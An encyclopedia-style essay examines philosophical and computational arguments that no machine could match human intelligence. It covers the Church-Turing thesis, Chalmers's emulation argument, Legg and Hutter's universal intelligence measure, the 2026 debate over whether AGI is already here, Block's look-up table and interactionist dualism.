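# Arguments that no machine can match human intelligence

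## What it would mean for machine intelligence to be impossible

Some philosophers and scientists hold that no machine, whatever its design or computing power, could ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A few argue from the belief that the mind is not physical, and others from theorems about computation, the chemistry of neurons, the complexity of living things or the skills of the body. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They call their claim modal, meaning that it covers what could happen as well as what will, and universal, meaning that it covers every machine anyone might ever build.

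The claim that AGI is impossible is stronger than the claim that it will come late, though the two are easily confused. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that human-level AI is possible and will probably arrive, but he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 roadmap for copying brains in software, gave about a 50 percent chance of success by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Someone could think these dates are a thousand years too early without denying that AGI is possible.

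The failure of current methods would not prove that machine intelligence is impossible. Chalmers lists four routes to AI: writing the program directly, machine learning, artificial evolution and copying the brain. A proof that language models can never reach AGI would rule out only one form of machine learning. Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their paper on flaws in the tests that AI companies use to show progress, but they concede that a flawed test does not show that a machine lacks the ability being tested.

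Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether it could match human intelligence. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of dualism about consciousness, the view that experience is something over and above the physical, but he still expects machines to out-think people. These views are consistent, because a machine might prove theorems and run companies without feeling anything.

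### Intelligence as what a system can do

Functional intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems, use language and reach goals, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it feels anything. AI research began with roughly this notion. The field got its name from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which Rapaport (2022) quotes in *Will AI Succeed?* The project's organisers wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. Most people who think AGI is impossible are, in effect, disputing this conjecture.

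Functional intelligence is different from functionalism, which is a theory about what minds are. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, not by the material that fills the role. On this view, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the thing that hurt it. Rapaport uses the example of visitors from space who impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry but turn out to have only a seething mixture of gases inside. Their mathematics and poetry are enough for functional intelligence. A functionalist would also credit them with real thoughts, provided that states of the gas play the roles that thoughts play in people. One can reject that further step and still agree that the visitors are functionally intelligent.

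### Turing machines, and what they leave open

Many arguments for impossibility, and many replies, rest on the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other such machine from its tape and do what that machine would do, so it serves as a simple model of almost every digital computer built since. A task is computable if a Turing machine could carry it out.

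Some tasks are not computable. The standard example is the halting function, which gives 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. No Turing machine can produce the right value in every case. Most real numbers are also uncomputable, meaning that no program generates their digits. This is because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many real numbers for any such list.

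The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, links Turing machines to the everyday idea of following a method. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, yields its result in finitely many steps, needs nothing beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight from the person following it. The thesis is that a Turing machine can do anything an effective method can do. When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) stresses that the thesis is about such clerks. It is a claim about procedures, not about physical systems such as brains, storms and stars.

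A different and much bolder claim is often given the same name. In its usual form today, it is that a universal Turing machine could simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. This is a claim about nature, and nobody has proved it. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that an ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the claim, though whether such starting conditions can physically occur remains open. In the claim's favor, every computing machine built so far computes only what a Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reviews the main designs for a machine that would compute more and finds none that anyone has shown to be buildable and reliable.

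People on both sides confuse the two claims. John Searle, one of the best-known critics of AI, once wrote that the possibility of simulating the brain's operations on a computer "follows trivially" from Church's thesis, but it doesn't follow. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis treats it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate. So a defender of AGI cannot cite a theorem guaranteeing that a computer could do what a brain does, and Landgrebe and Smith are right to call the physical version a conjecture. But anyone who says that the brain does uncomputable things has to show that too.

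### Four strengths of "impossible"

"Impossible" can mean at least four things here:

1. Impossible by logic: no Turing machine can compute the halting function.
2. Impossible by the laws of physics: a computer that finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time, by building ever smaller and faster copies of itself, is consistent with Newton's mechanics, but the atomic and quantum nature of matter forbids it.
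3. Impossible by feasible computation: a truth table for a logical formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 rows, and a machine that checked a billion billion rows every second would need some 40,000 years to get through them.
4. Impossible by known methods: no technique can yet record every spike of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found.

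An in-principle barrier is a reason why no artificial system could have an ability, however much time, money or ingenuity went into building it. A limit of known methods is not an in-principle barrier, since a single invention can remove it. A problem is called intractable if it is computable but needs resources that grow too fast for any real computer. Testing a formula with 100 variables by truth table would take too long, but someone may find a quicker way to test it. Intractability therefore creates an in-principle barrier only if every quicker way can be ruled out, including rough methods that are right often enough to be useful.

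Even the logical limit applies only to some kinds of machine. No Turing machine can compute the halting function, but a machine that took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third and so on could. It would finish infinitely many steps within two moments. Such a machine is logically possible, although it is very probably physically impossible.

Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting proof has. He sets aside physical limits and concludes only that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail, not that it will succeed. Landgrebe and Smith are harder to classify, because they call AGI mathematically impossible but say they do not hold a complex system's behaviour to be uncomputable once its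 equations are known. They argue that nobody can get the equations, the parameters or the starting state, which for a brain would mean some 10^26 interacting particles. Taken by itself, that is a limit of known methods, so their claim of impossibility depends on their reasons for thinking the limit is permanent.

### The emulation argument

The case for possibility that deniers most need to answer comes from Chalmers. He takes "emulation" to mean simulating a system's inner processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and argues as follows:

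1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be human-level AI unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers adds "before long" to the claim about emulation, meaning within centuries.

By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to fit this description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He gives two reasons to think we can emulate it. The first is that we could simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we liked. This claim is close to the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis and shares its uncertainty. The second is that science has kept getting better at simulating biological systems.

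Zanichelli and colleagues describe real progress. The cost of tracing one neuron's wiring fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain reproduce known circuit activity. But the models still mostly leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. In his reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers guessed that it would take one century to simulate cells and their connections well, another for whatever remains inside the neuron, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted these figures were rough. The progress since then is consistent with his premise but far from proving it.

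Zanichelli and colleagues also use "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers, requiring it to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. Today's language models are not emulations in either sense, so their successes and failures do not test this argument.

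Anyone who denies that machine intelligence is possible has to reject one of these premises. Some say that the brain is more than a machine. They include dualists in the tradition of Descartes, who hold that something non-physical acts on the brain, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans surpass any machine. Others deny that we can emulate the brain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine could do so. Landgrebe and Smith also reject this premise, though as strict materialists they accept that the brain is physical. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block accept, at least for the sake of argument, that we could emulate the brain, but deny that the emulation would have a mind or be intelligent.

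Chalmers deals with Searle and Block by stipulation. For the purposes of the argument, he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. This refutes neither of them, and Searle can fairly say that the word "intelligence" now covers something he never meant to discuss. But the stipulation makes clear which conclusion is at stake. A system with the outputs of a superhuman scientist will change the world whether or not it is conscious, and most people who worry or hope about AGI have that effect in mind.

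Chalmers answers Penrose and Dreyfus by pointing out that an AI need not be a digital computer, or a computational system of any kind. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he allows that these processes are physical. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows rules for handling symbols, but he allows that it may be another sort of mechanism. In either case, engineers might build something that exploits the same processes. Chalmers regards the Cartesian dualist as the most important remaining opponent. He finds little evidence for a non-physical mind that acts on the brain, but says the question is not entirely settled.

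### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, can produce it too. An opponent could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too long and complicated to replicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

The best objection to the evolutionary argument is that evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails almost everywhere else. Our existence is therefore little evidence of how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence. Chalmers gave this objection, and a related one about complexity, enough weight to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation. But the evolutionary argument is more than strong enough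 against a claim of impossibility, because luck affects only how long a blind search would take. If the search succeeded once by physical means, the laws of physics allow at least one arrangement of matter to have human-level intelligence. Anyone who claims that machine intelligence is impossible has to explain why nobody could ever build another such arrangement, or anything else that does as well.

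### Three questions for any argument

These exchanges suggest some questions for anyone who says that AGI is impossible. One is whether the argument concerns what a system can do. Several of Chalmers's commentators feared that AI would leave out something crucial to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that the emulation argument still holds if intelligence is equated with understanding, and that a robot can have a body and live among other intelligent systems. Such an objection counts against functional intelligence only if it specifies something that the machine will fail to do. The claim that a machine "will not really understand" doesn't meet this requirement unless someone adds what a system without real understanding would get wrong.

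An argument that covers only digital computers, rather than every artificial system, would not show that machine intelligence is impossible. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that humans work at a level above Turing machines that ordinary AI can never reach. Chalmers answered that if this is true of humans, nature presumably contains processes that no Turing machine can match, and builders could try to use them. An argument restricted to digital computers would still matter a great deal, because nearly all current AI runs on them.

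A limit on machines puts human intelligence out of their reach only if human brains are exempt from it. Many limits apply to both. A person with a pencil cannot compute the halting function either, and an intractable problem does not become easy because a person is working on it. Anyone who claims that a limit applies only to machines has to explain why brains are exempt, which is awkward for materialists. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics cannot model the open-ended processes of the real world, but that the human brain responds to them adequately without any preparation. Since they think the brain is wholly physical, they need to explain what it has that no artefact could be given. A dualist can answer that humans have a non-physical mind, but has to find evidence for it.

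## Defining intelligence, and the objection that the deniers have no definition

People who think AGI is possible often complain that its deniers never define intelligence exactly, so nobody can test the denial. This definition objection poses a dilemma. If intelligence is what a system can do, then those who say machines cannot have it should be able to name a task that every machine will fail. If intelligence is something else, such as an inner process or a kind of experience, then a machine might lack it and still outdo people at everything, so the denial doesn't limit what machines will be able to do.

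A denier might answer that the inner process matters because nothing else could produce the behaviour. That view is reasonable, but it implies that machines without the process will fail at something, and the denier still has to say what that is.

The objection does not apply to all the deniers. Lucas and Penrose name a task, seeing that certain mathematical sentences are true, and Landgrebe and Smith name another, coping with situations that nobody prepared for. These claims may be wrong, but they are definite enough to argue about.

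The demand for a task goes back to the start of the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that if common usage settled what the words mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Anyone who denies that machines can think then has to predict that the machine will lose or explain why winning would not count.

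### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence exactly. They collected definitions from psychologists and found that most describe an individual who succeeds at something in partly unknown surroundings. Their own summary was that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They rejected definitions that rely on abstract thinking, imagination or consciousness, because those terms would need definitions too.

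To make this exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action, or into odds for each possible action.
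- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the chances of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a Turing machine can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
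- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. They want the measure to reward agents that expect 10, so it gives simple environments more weight.

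An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum works. One environment rewards the agent for always pressing the left button, another for switching buttons every turn, and the third for winning at chess. Suppose their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer). The example compares a program that can only play chess with a simple learner that remembers its last two moves and repeats whatever earned a reward.

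| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switch buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | | about 0.001 | 0.325 |

The learner scores more than 300 times as high, though it would lose every game of chess. Legg and Hutter also rank a learner of this kind above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, but they give no figures.

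The formula does not refer to what the agent is made of or whether it feels anything. Legg and Hutter say that the agent could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The measure is therefore an exact definition of functional intelligence, and a denier who accepts it has to argue that no machine could score as high as a person.

Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because K is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a way to approximate them. The highest possible score belongs to an ideal agent that Hutter named AIXI, which no computer could run. This does not show that machines cannot match humans, because no human is AIXI either. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, but they suspected that the score might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from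 the human senses.

A worse problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If we choose a reference machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 1 bit to describe, and the two button games 11 and 12 bits. The chess program's score would then rise to 0.5 and the learner's would fall to about 0.0006, putting the chess program ahead.

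Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. In the example the shift is only 9 bits, but that changes a weight in the score by a factor of 512. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them.

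So the people who demand a definition have one themselves, and it is far more precise than anything the deniers have produced. But we still can't use it to determine whether a given machine is more intelligent than a given person.

### The claim that AI is already there

Most people who argue about AGI use a looser definition based on human tasks. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current AI already has human-level intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim about earlier models. If either is right, no argument that human-level AI is impossible can be sound, because it already exists.

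Chen and his co-authors start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They ask for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They admit there is no sharp threshold. Humans clearly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and we can judge other systems by comparison with these.

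Erika Johnson describes their three levels of evidence in an account for the University of California. The lowest level requires a system to hold an ordinary conversation, and in March 2025 judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors held that language models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third when so few people reach it. They think we should judge machines the way we judge other people, only by what they say and do.

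They give short answers to a long list of objections. Language models have no body, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. The models don't set their own goals, but people would also call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly without setting any goals. The models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

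Philosophers who discussed the article at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found parts of its argument too hasty. Daniel Story noticed that the definition seems to change halfway through. It begins with the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving a body. But when critics bring up the body, Chen and his co-authors accuse them of being too attached to the human case, though they themselves chose humans as the standard. Will Conner objected that general intelligence might well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example does not show otherwise.

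Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more sweeping reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, a standard they attribute to Legg and Hutter. High marks on known tests are weak evidence of such competence, especially when companies train their models on similar questions. This is a fair point, and researchers can check it by giving the models unfamiliar work. But it concerns the models of early 2026, so it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

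But Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also say that good behaviour is never enough, because different processes can produce the same output. That conflicts with the standard they had just cited, Legg and Hutter's formula, which measures only results. Their own example doesn't help them much either, because it shows a difference in behaviour. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, the two often agreed, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts anyway. A better test would pick up this tendency to be too confident.

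### Feser's three complaints

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) accuses Chen and his co-authors of having no serious definition of intelligence themselves, and he gives three reasons.

1. The definition is circular. It explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, but a cognitive task is usually understood as one that takes intelligence.
2. The definition is too broad. If a miner defines gold as a yellow metal, he can't use the definition to show that he has found gold, because pyrite would fit it too. In the same way, a definition by tasks cannot separate real intelligence from a good imitation.
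3. The definition names the effects of intelligence and leaves out its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical make-up, and the make-up is what a definition should state. Feser thinks that skill in mathematics, language and science likewise follows from something deeper, the power to form abstract concepts and reason with them.

The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer. One can replace the word "cognitive" with a list of tasks, such as proving a particular theorem, translating a contract, or working out why a patient has a fever. The list will be long and a bit arbitrary, but it won't be circular.

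The comparison with pyrite helps Feser less than it seems to. We know that pyrite isn't gold because it is much less dense and shatters under a hammer, whereas gold flattens. If imitation intelligence resembles pyrite, the denier should be able to describe a test that it fails. If no test could ever distinguish it from real intelligence, then the imitation is good enough for anyone who wants theorems or medical diagnoses.

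Feser's complaint about essences is legitimate if the aim is to say what thought is, but Legg and Hutter had another aim. They deliberately treated intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, because humans may lack some of the capacities that could produce it. Feser also argues that mathematics and language can't be the essence of intelligence because immaturity or brain damage can block them. As one reader of his post pointed out, immaturity and brain damage can also stop a person from forming abstract concepts.

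Another reader put the dilemma to Feser and asked whether there is any behaviour that computers will never manage because it takes intelligence. Feser's post doesn't name one. He says that AI programs can be tripped up, but allows that more data or better algorithms might fix such errors. The result, he says, would only be a more convincing simulation. He compares AI to stage magic, which stays a trick however good it gets. But stage magicians can't do everything that a real sorcerer could, and people would care a great deal if one of them began to break the laws of physics, whatever they called it. Feser's conclusion about whether machines think leaves open whether they will be able to do everything that people do by thinking.

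### The look-up table

The standard example of sensible behaviour without intelligence is the look-up table. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and Block worked it out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Block began by revising Turing's test, because he thought human judges were too easy to fool. His example was a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning stock questions. The inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the disposition to give sensible replies to whatever anybody might type. He later replaced "disposition" with "capacity", to allow for intelligent beings who are paralysed or prefer to play dumb.

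Then he described a machine that would meet this definition without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of, say, an hour, and keep the ones in which one party talks like a sensible person. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. It continues this way until the hour is up, searching the list without doing any reasoning.

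The list would be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4699, possible 1,000-word sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Throwing out the nonsense would not help much, because even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^1000 conversations to store.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the table to argue against the *Nature* article. He argued that doing tasks through a keyboard can't be what intelligence is, because a big enough table could do any of them. He accepted that nobody could build the table but thought this irrelevant, because the example is about what "intelligence" means. He also denied that treating people and machines differently is mere prejudice. He argued that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is relevant evidence, just as a shopper who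 hears that the market is full of fake fruit should look harder at an apple.

Maudlin is right that behaviour does not guarantee thought. One published reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that something in the machine's use of language, and not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Still, the table shows less about real machines than Maudlin suggests. He says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A program that fits in a data centre can't hold an entry for every conversation. Unlike the table, it has to work out most of its answers from patterns that many conversations share. Whether that amounts to thinking is a further question.

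Block did not mean to rule out intelligent machines either. He imagined Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work quite differently, and he wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right answers don't count as intelligent.

The table also counts against the claim that human conversation is beyond computation. A finite table is computable, however large, so for any typed conversation of limited length, there is a Turing machine that would reply exactly as a particular person would have. Any in-principle barrier to machine conversation must therefore involve more than logic: physics, limits on feasible computation, or some reason why nobody could find a program that is both small enough and good enough.

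### Is there such a thing as human-level intelligence?

Some critics think that both sides are arguing about something that doesn't exist. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to whether AI has it is partly yes and partly no. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar case with mathematics. He argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing power the system may use. People differ too much from one another for "human-level" to settle any of this. No algorithm could pass a test that included every task, because none can solve the halting problem, and the result of any narrower test depends on which tasks are chosen. Majumdar complains that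 without such details, those who announce that AGI is near aren't making a claim that could turn out false. The same complaint applies to those who say it will never come.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against a single scale of intelligence. They too define intelligence by goals and environments, but they deny that the results can be added up in a non-arbitrary way. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and another just as plausible would give a very different one. The standard for "human-level" also changes, since chess counted as a high point of intellect until computers mastered it. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Neither a high IQ score nor one silly error proves much about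 a machine's general intelligence. People see optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, apart from the statistical factor known as *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. In an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker argued that *g* only measures differences among humans and can't be applied to machines. In the 1970s, a few lines of code could already beat anyone at recalling digits. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anybody can imagine Superman and would recognise him on sight, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and taking more steroids wouldn't give anyone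 those powers.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had confused whether a concept is coherent with whether physics allows it. A concept is coherent if we would recognise an example of it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though physics forbids one. If superintelligence is coherent too, the only question left is whether physics allows it. Aaronson saw no reason why physics would forbid it, since the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply constrained the human brain, which did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. He then asked whether Pinker was predicting that machines that do everything important better than we do would take thousands of years to arrive, or that they might come this century and still be nothing to worry about.

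Pinker gave driving as an example in his answer. He had expected computers to master it long before, and it still looked years or even decades away. The example was a good one because people could check it. Aaronson answered that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers, and Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. This shows that a denier who names a task risks seeing a machine do it, but it doesn't refute Pinker, who never said that driving was impossible for computers and whose main point was that each skill takes its own engineering.

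Doubts about the scale don't support the claim that AGI is impossible, because if "human-level" has no clear meaning, neither does "no machine will ever reach human level".

### Comparing capacities instead

Chalmers suggests a way to proceed without settling on a definition of intelligence. His main subject is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. He first states the argument as if intelligence were a single quantity, then restates it without using the word. The second version requires only particular capacities that can be compared between systems.

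He labels one of these G, and requires that a system with more G be at least proportionately better at making systems that have G. Programming ability might meet this requirement. The other, H, is something we care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning, and it must rise when G rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, that machine can build one with still more, and H rises along with G unless something intervenes.

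Chalmers admits that the link between G and H needs evidence in each case. It is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. But the link only has to hold for some type of system that we could build. It can also be indirect, since a brilliant programmer who is bad at diplomacy may still be able to write a program that is good at it.

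The same approach works for the claim that machines can never match us. We can ask whether a machine could write software, find proofs, run a laboratory or calm a frightened child as well as a person can, instead of asking whether it could be intelligent. Someone who thinks there is an in-principle barrier can then say which of these it blocks, and why. A barrier to just one of them would show that no machine could match people at everything, but machines could still overtake us at everything else, including the design of other machines.

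## Non-physical minds that act on the brain

Interactionist dualists hold that the mind is not physical and that it causes events in the brain. On their view, when someone decides to raise an arm, an immaterial mind makes the decision and triggers the nerve signals that lift the arm. Interactionists can therefore reject the first step of the emulation argument. If a non-physical mind partly controls the brain, a copy of every neuron would still leave out that mind.

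### Descartes's two tests

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes treated almost all of a living body as a machine. He compared the heartbeat to the movement of a clock and thought that sleep, dreams, hunger and memory also had mechanical explanations. He wrote that if a machine had the organs and outward form of an ape, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from a real ape. But he thought people could tell a machine in human form from a real human, and he offered two tests for doing so.

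One of Descartes's tests is conversation. He could easily imagine a machine that utters words, and even cries out in pain when somebody touches it in a certain place, but not one that varies its words to reply fittingly to whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought that having the right organs is not enough, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words but can't hold a conversation, while people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own.

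Descartes's other test is the range of things a machine can do. He argued that a machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but would fail at others, and that those failures would show it did not act from knowledge. He did not take excellence at a single task as evidence of a mind, since nobody thinks a clock has a mind even though it measures time better than any person does.

Descartes expected machines to fail because he saw reason as "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A machine that could cope with everything in life would need an absurd number of organs. He called this "morally impossible", which at the time meant that we can safely assume it never happens, though it is logically possible. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must create it expressly.

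Descartes wrongly assumed that every machine would need a separate part for each reply. He was right that nobody could build such a machine, which would be a clockwork version of Block's look-up table. But Turing's universal machine has one fixed set of parts and, given the right instructions, can do what any other Turing machine does. A language model uses the same stored numbers to answer questions about tax and Greek verbs, including questions its makers never thought of. So a machine can also be a general-purpose instrument, and anyone who thinks that human reason goes further needs a different argument.

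### The argument in three premises

A modern interactionist can drop the claim about organs and argue as follows:

1. A non-physical mind causes some of the behaviour that makes people intelligent.
2. No physical mechanism could reproduce what that mind contributes.
3. No artefact could acquire such a mind.

If all three premises are true, no artefact will ever match people at everything.

Dualism alone does not establish any of them. Epiphenomenalists, for example, are dualists who think conscious experience causes nothing, so they should expect a perfect copy of the brain to behave just like the original. The usual reasons for believing in a soul don't help much either. Cutter, in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, mentions several: consciousness is hard to fit into the physical world, a person's experiences at any moment seem to belong to one subject, and there seems to be a definite answer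 to whether someone alive today is the same person as a child in an old photograph. These may be good reasons, but none implies that the soul makes the body do anything that physical processes alone could not. Followers of Aquinas have a separate argument for an immaterial intellect, based on the precision of thought.

### Does anything non-physical move the brain?

The main objection to interactionism is the causal closure of physics, the principle that physical causes are enough to account for every physical event, or at least for its probability. If closure holds, an arm rises because of nerve signals, the signals occur because of earlier events in the brain, and the soul isn't needed to explain the movement. A dualist could reply that the movement has two complete causes, one physical and one non-physical. But then the arm would have risen without the soul, so a machine would not be at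 a disadvantage for lacking one.

The evidence for closure is indirect. Physiologists can explain a nerve impulse by the flow of charged atoms through channels in the cell's membrane, and nobody has found a neuron that fires without a sufficient physical cause. But nobody can yet record all the neurons in a brain at once, so a weak or rare non-physical influence might have escaped notice. Even Chalmers, who is sympathetic to dualism about consciousness, found little evidence for such an influence, though he left the question open. The premise that non-physical minds act on the brain therefore seems likely to be false, and it seems fair to expect its defenders to produce a measurement.

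Some dualists appeal to quantum mechanics, where the state of a system doesn't determine what happens next. They suggest that the mind might pick one of the possible outcomes without breaking any law. But quantum theory still fixes the odds. If the mind changes them, the theory is wrong about brains, and a careful enough experiment should reveal the error. If the mind leaves all the odds unchanged, including the odds of every combination of events, a device with a physical source of randomness could show the same statistical pattern of behaviour with no mind acting on it.

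### Could a machine imitate the mind's contribution?

Suppose that a soul does act on the brain. According to Cutter, brain states cause experiences in the soul, and the soul's intentions cause movements of the body. If this interaction is lawful, some rule relates what the soul receives to what it sends back. Engineers could add that rule to their emulation of the brain without having a soul, just as astronomers predicted the motions of the planets long before anyone could say what gravity was.

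The rule that relates a soul's outputs to its inputs might be very hard to find, because nobody can observe a soul directly and it might have memories of its own that affect its responses years later. But its inputs and outputs are events in the brain, which instruments can record in principle. The rule might also be uncomputable, but the dualist would have to show that it is. Calling the soul non-physical doesn't show this, since taking place outside space doesn't make a process harder to compute.

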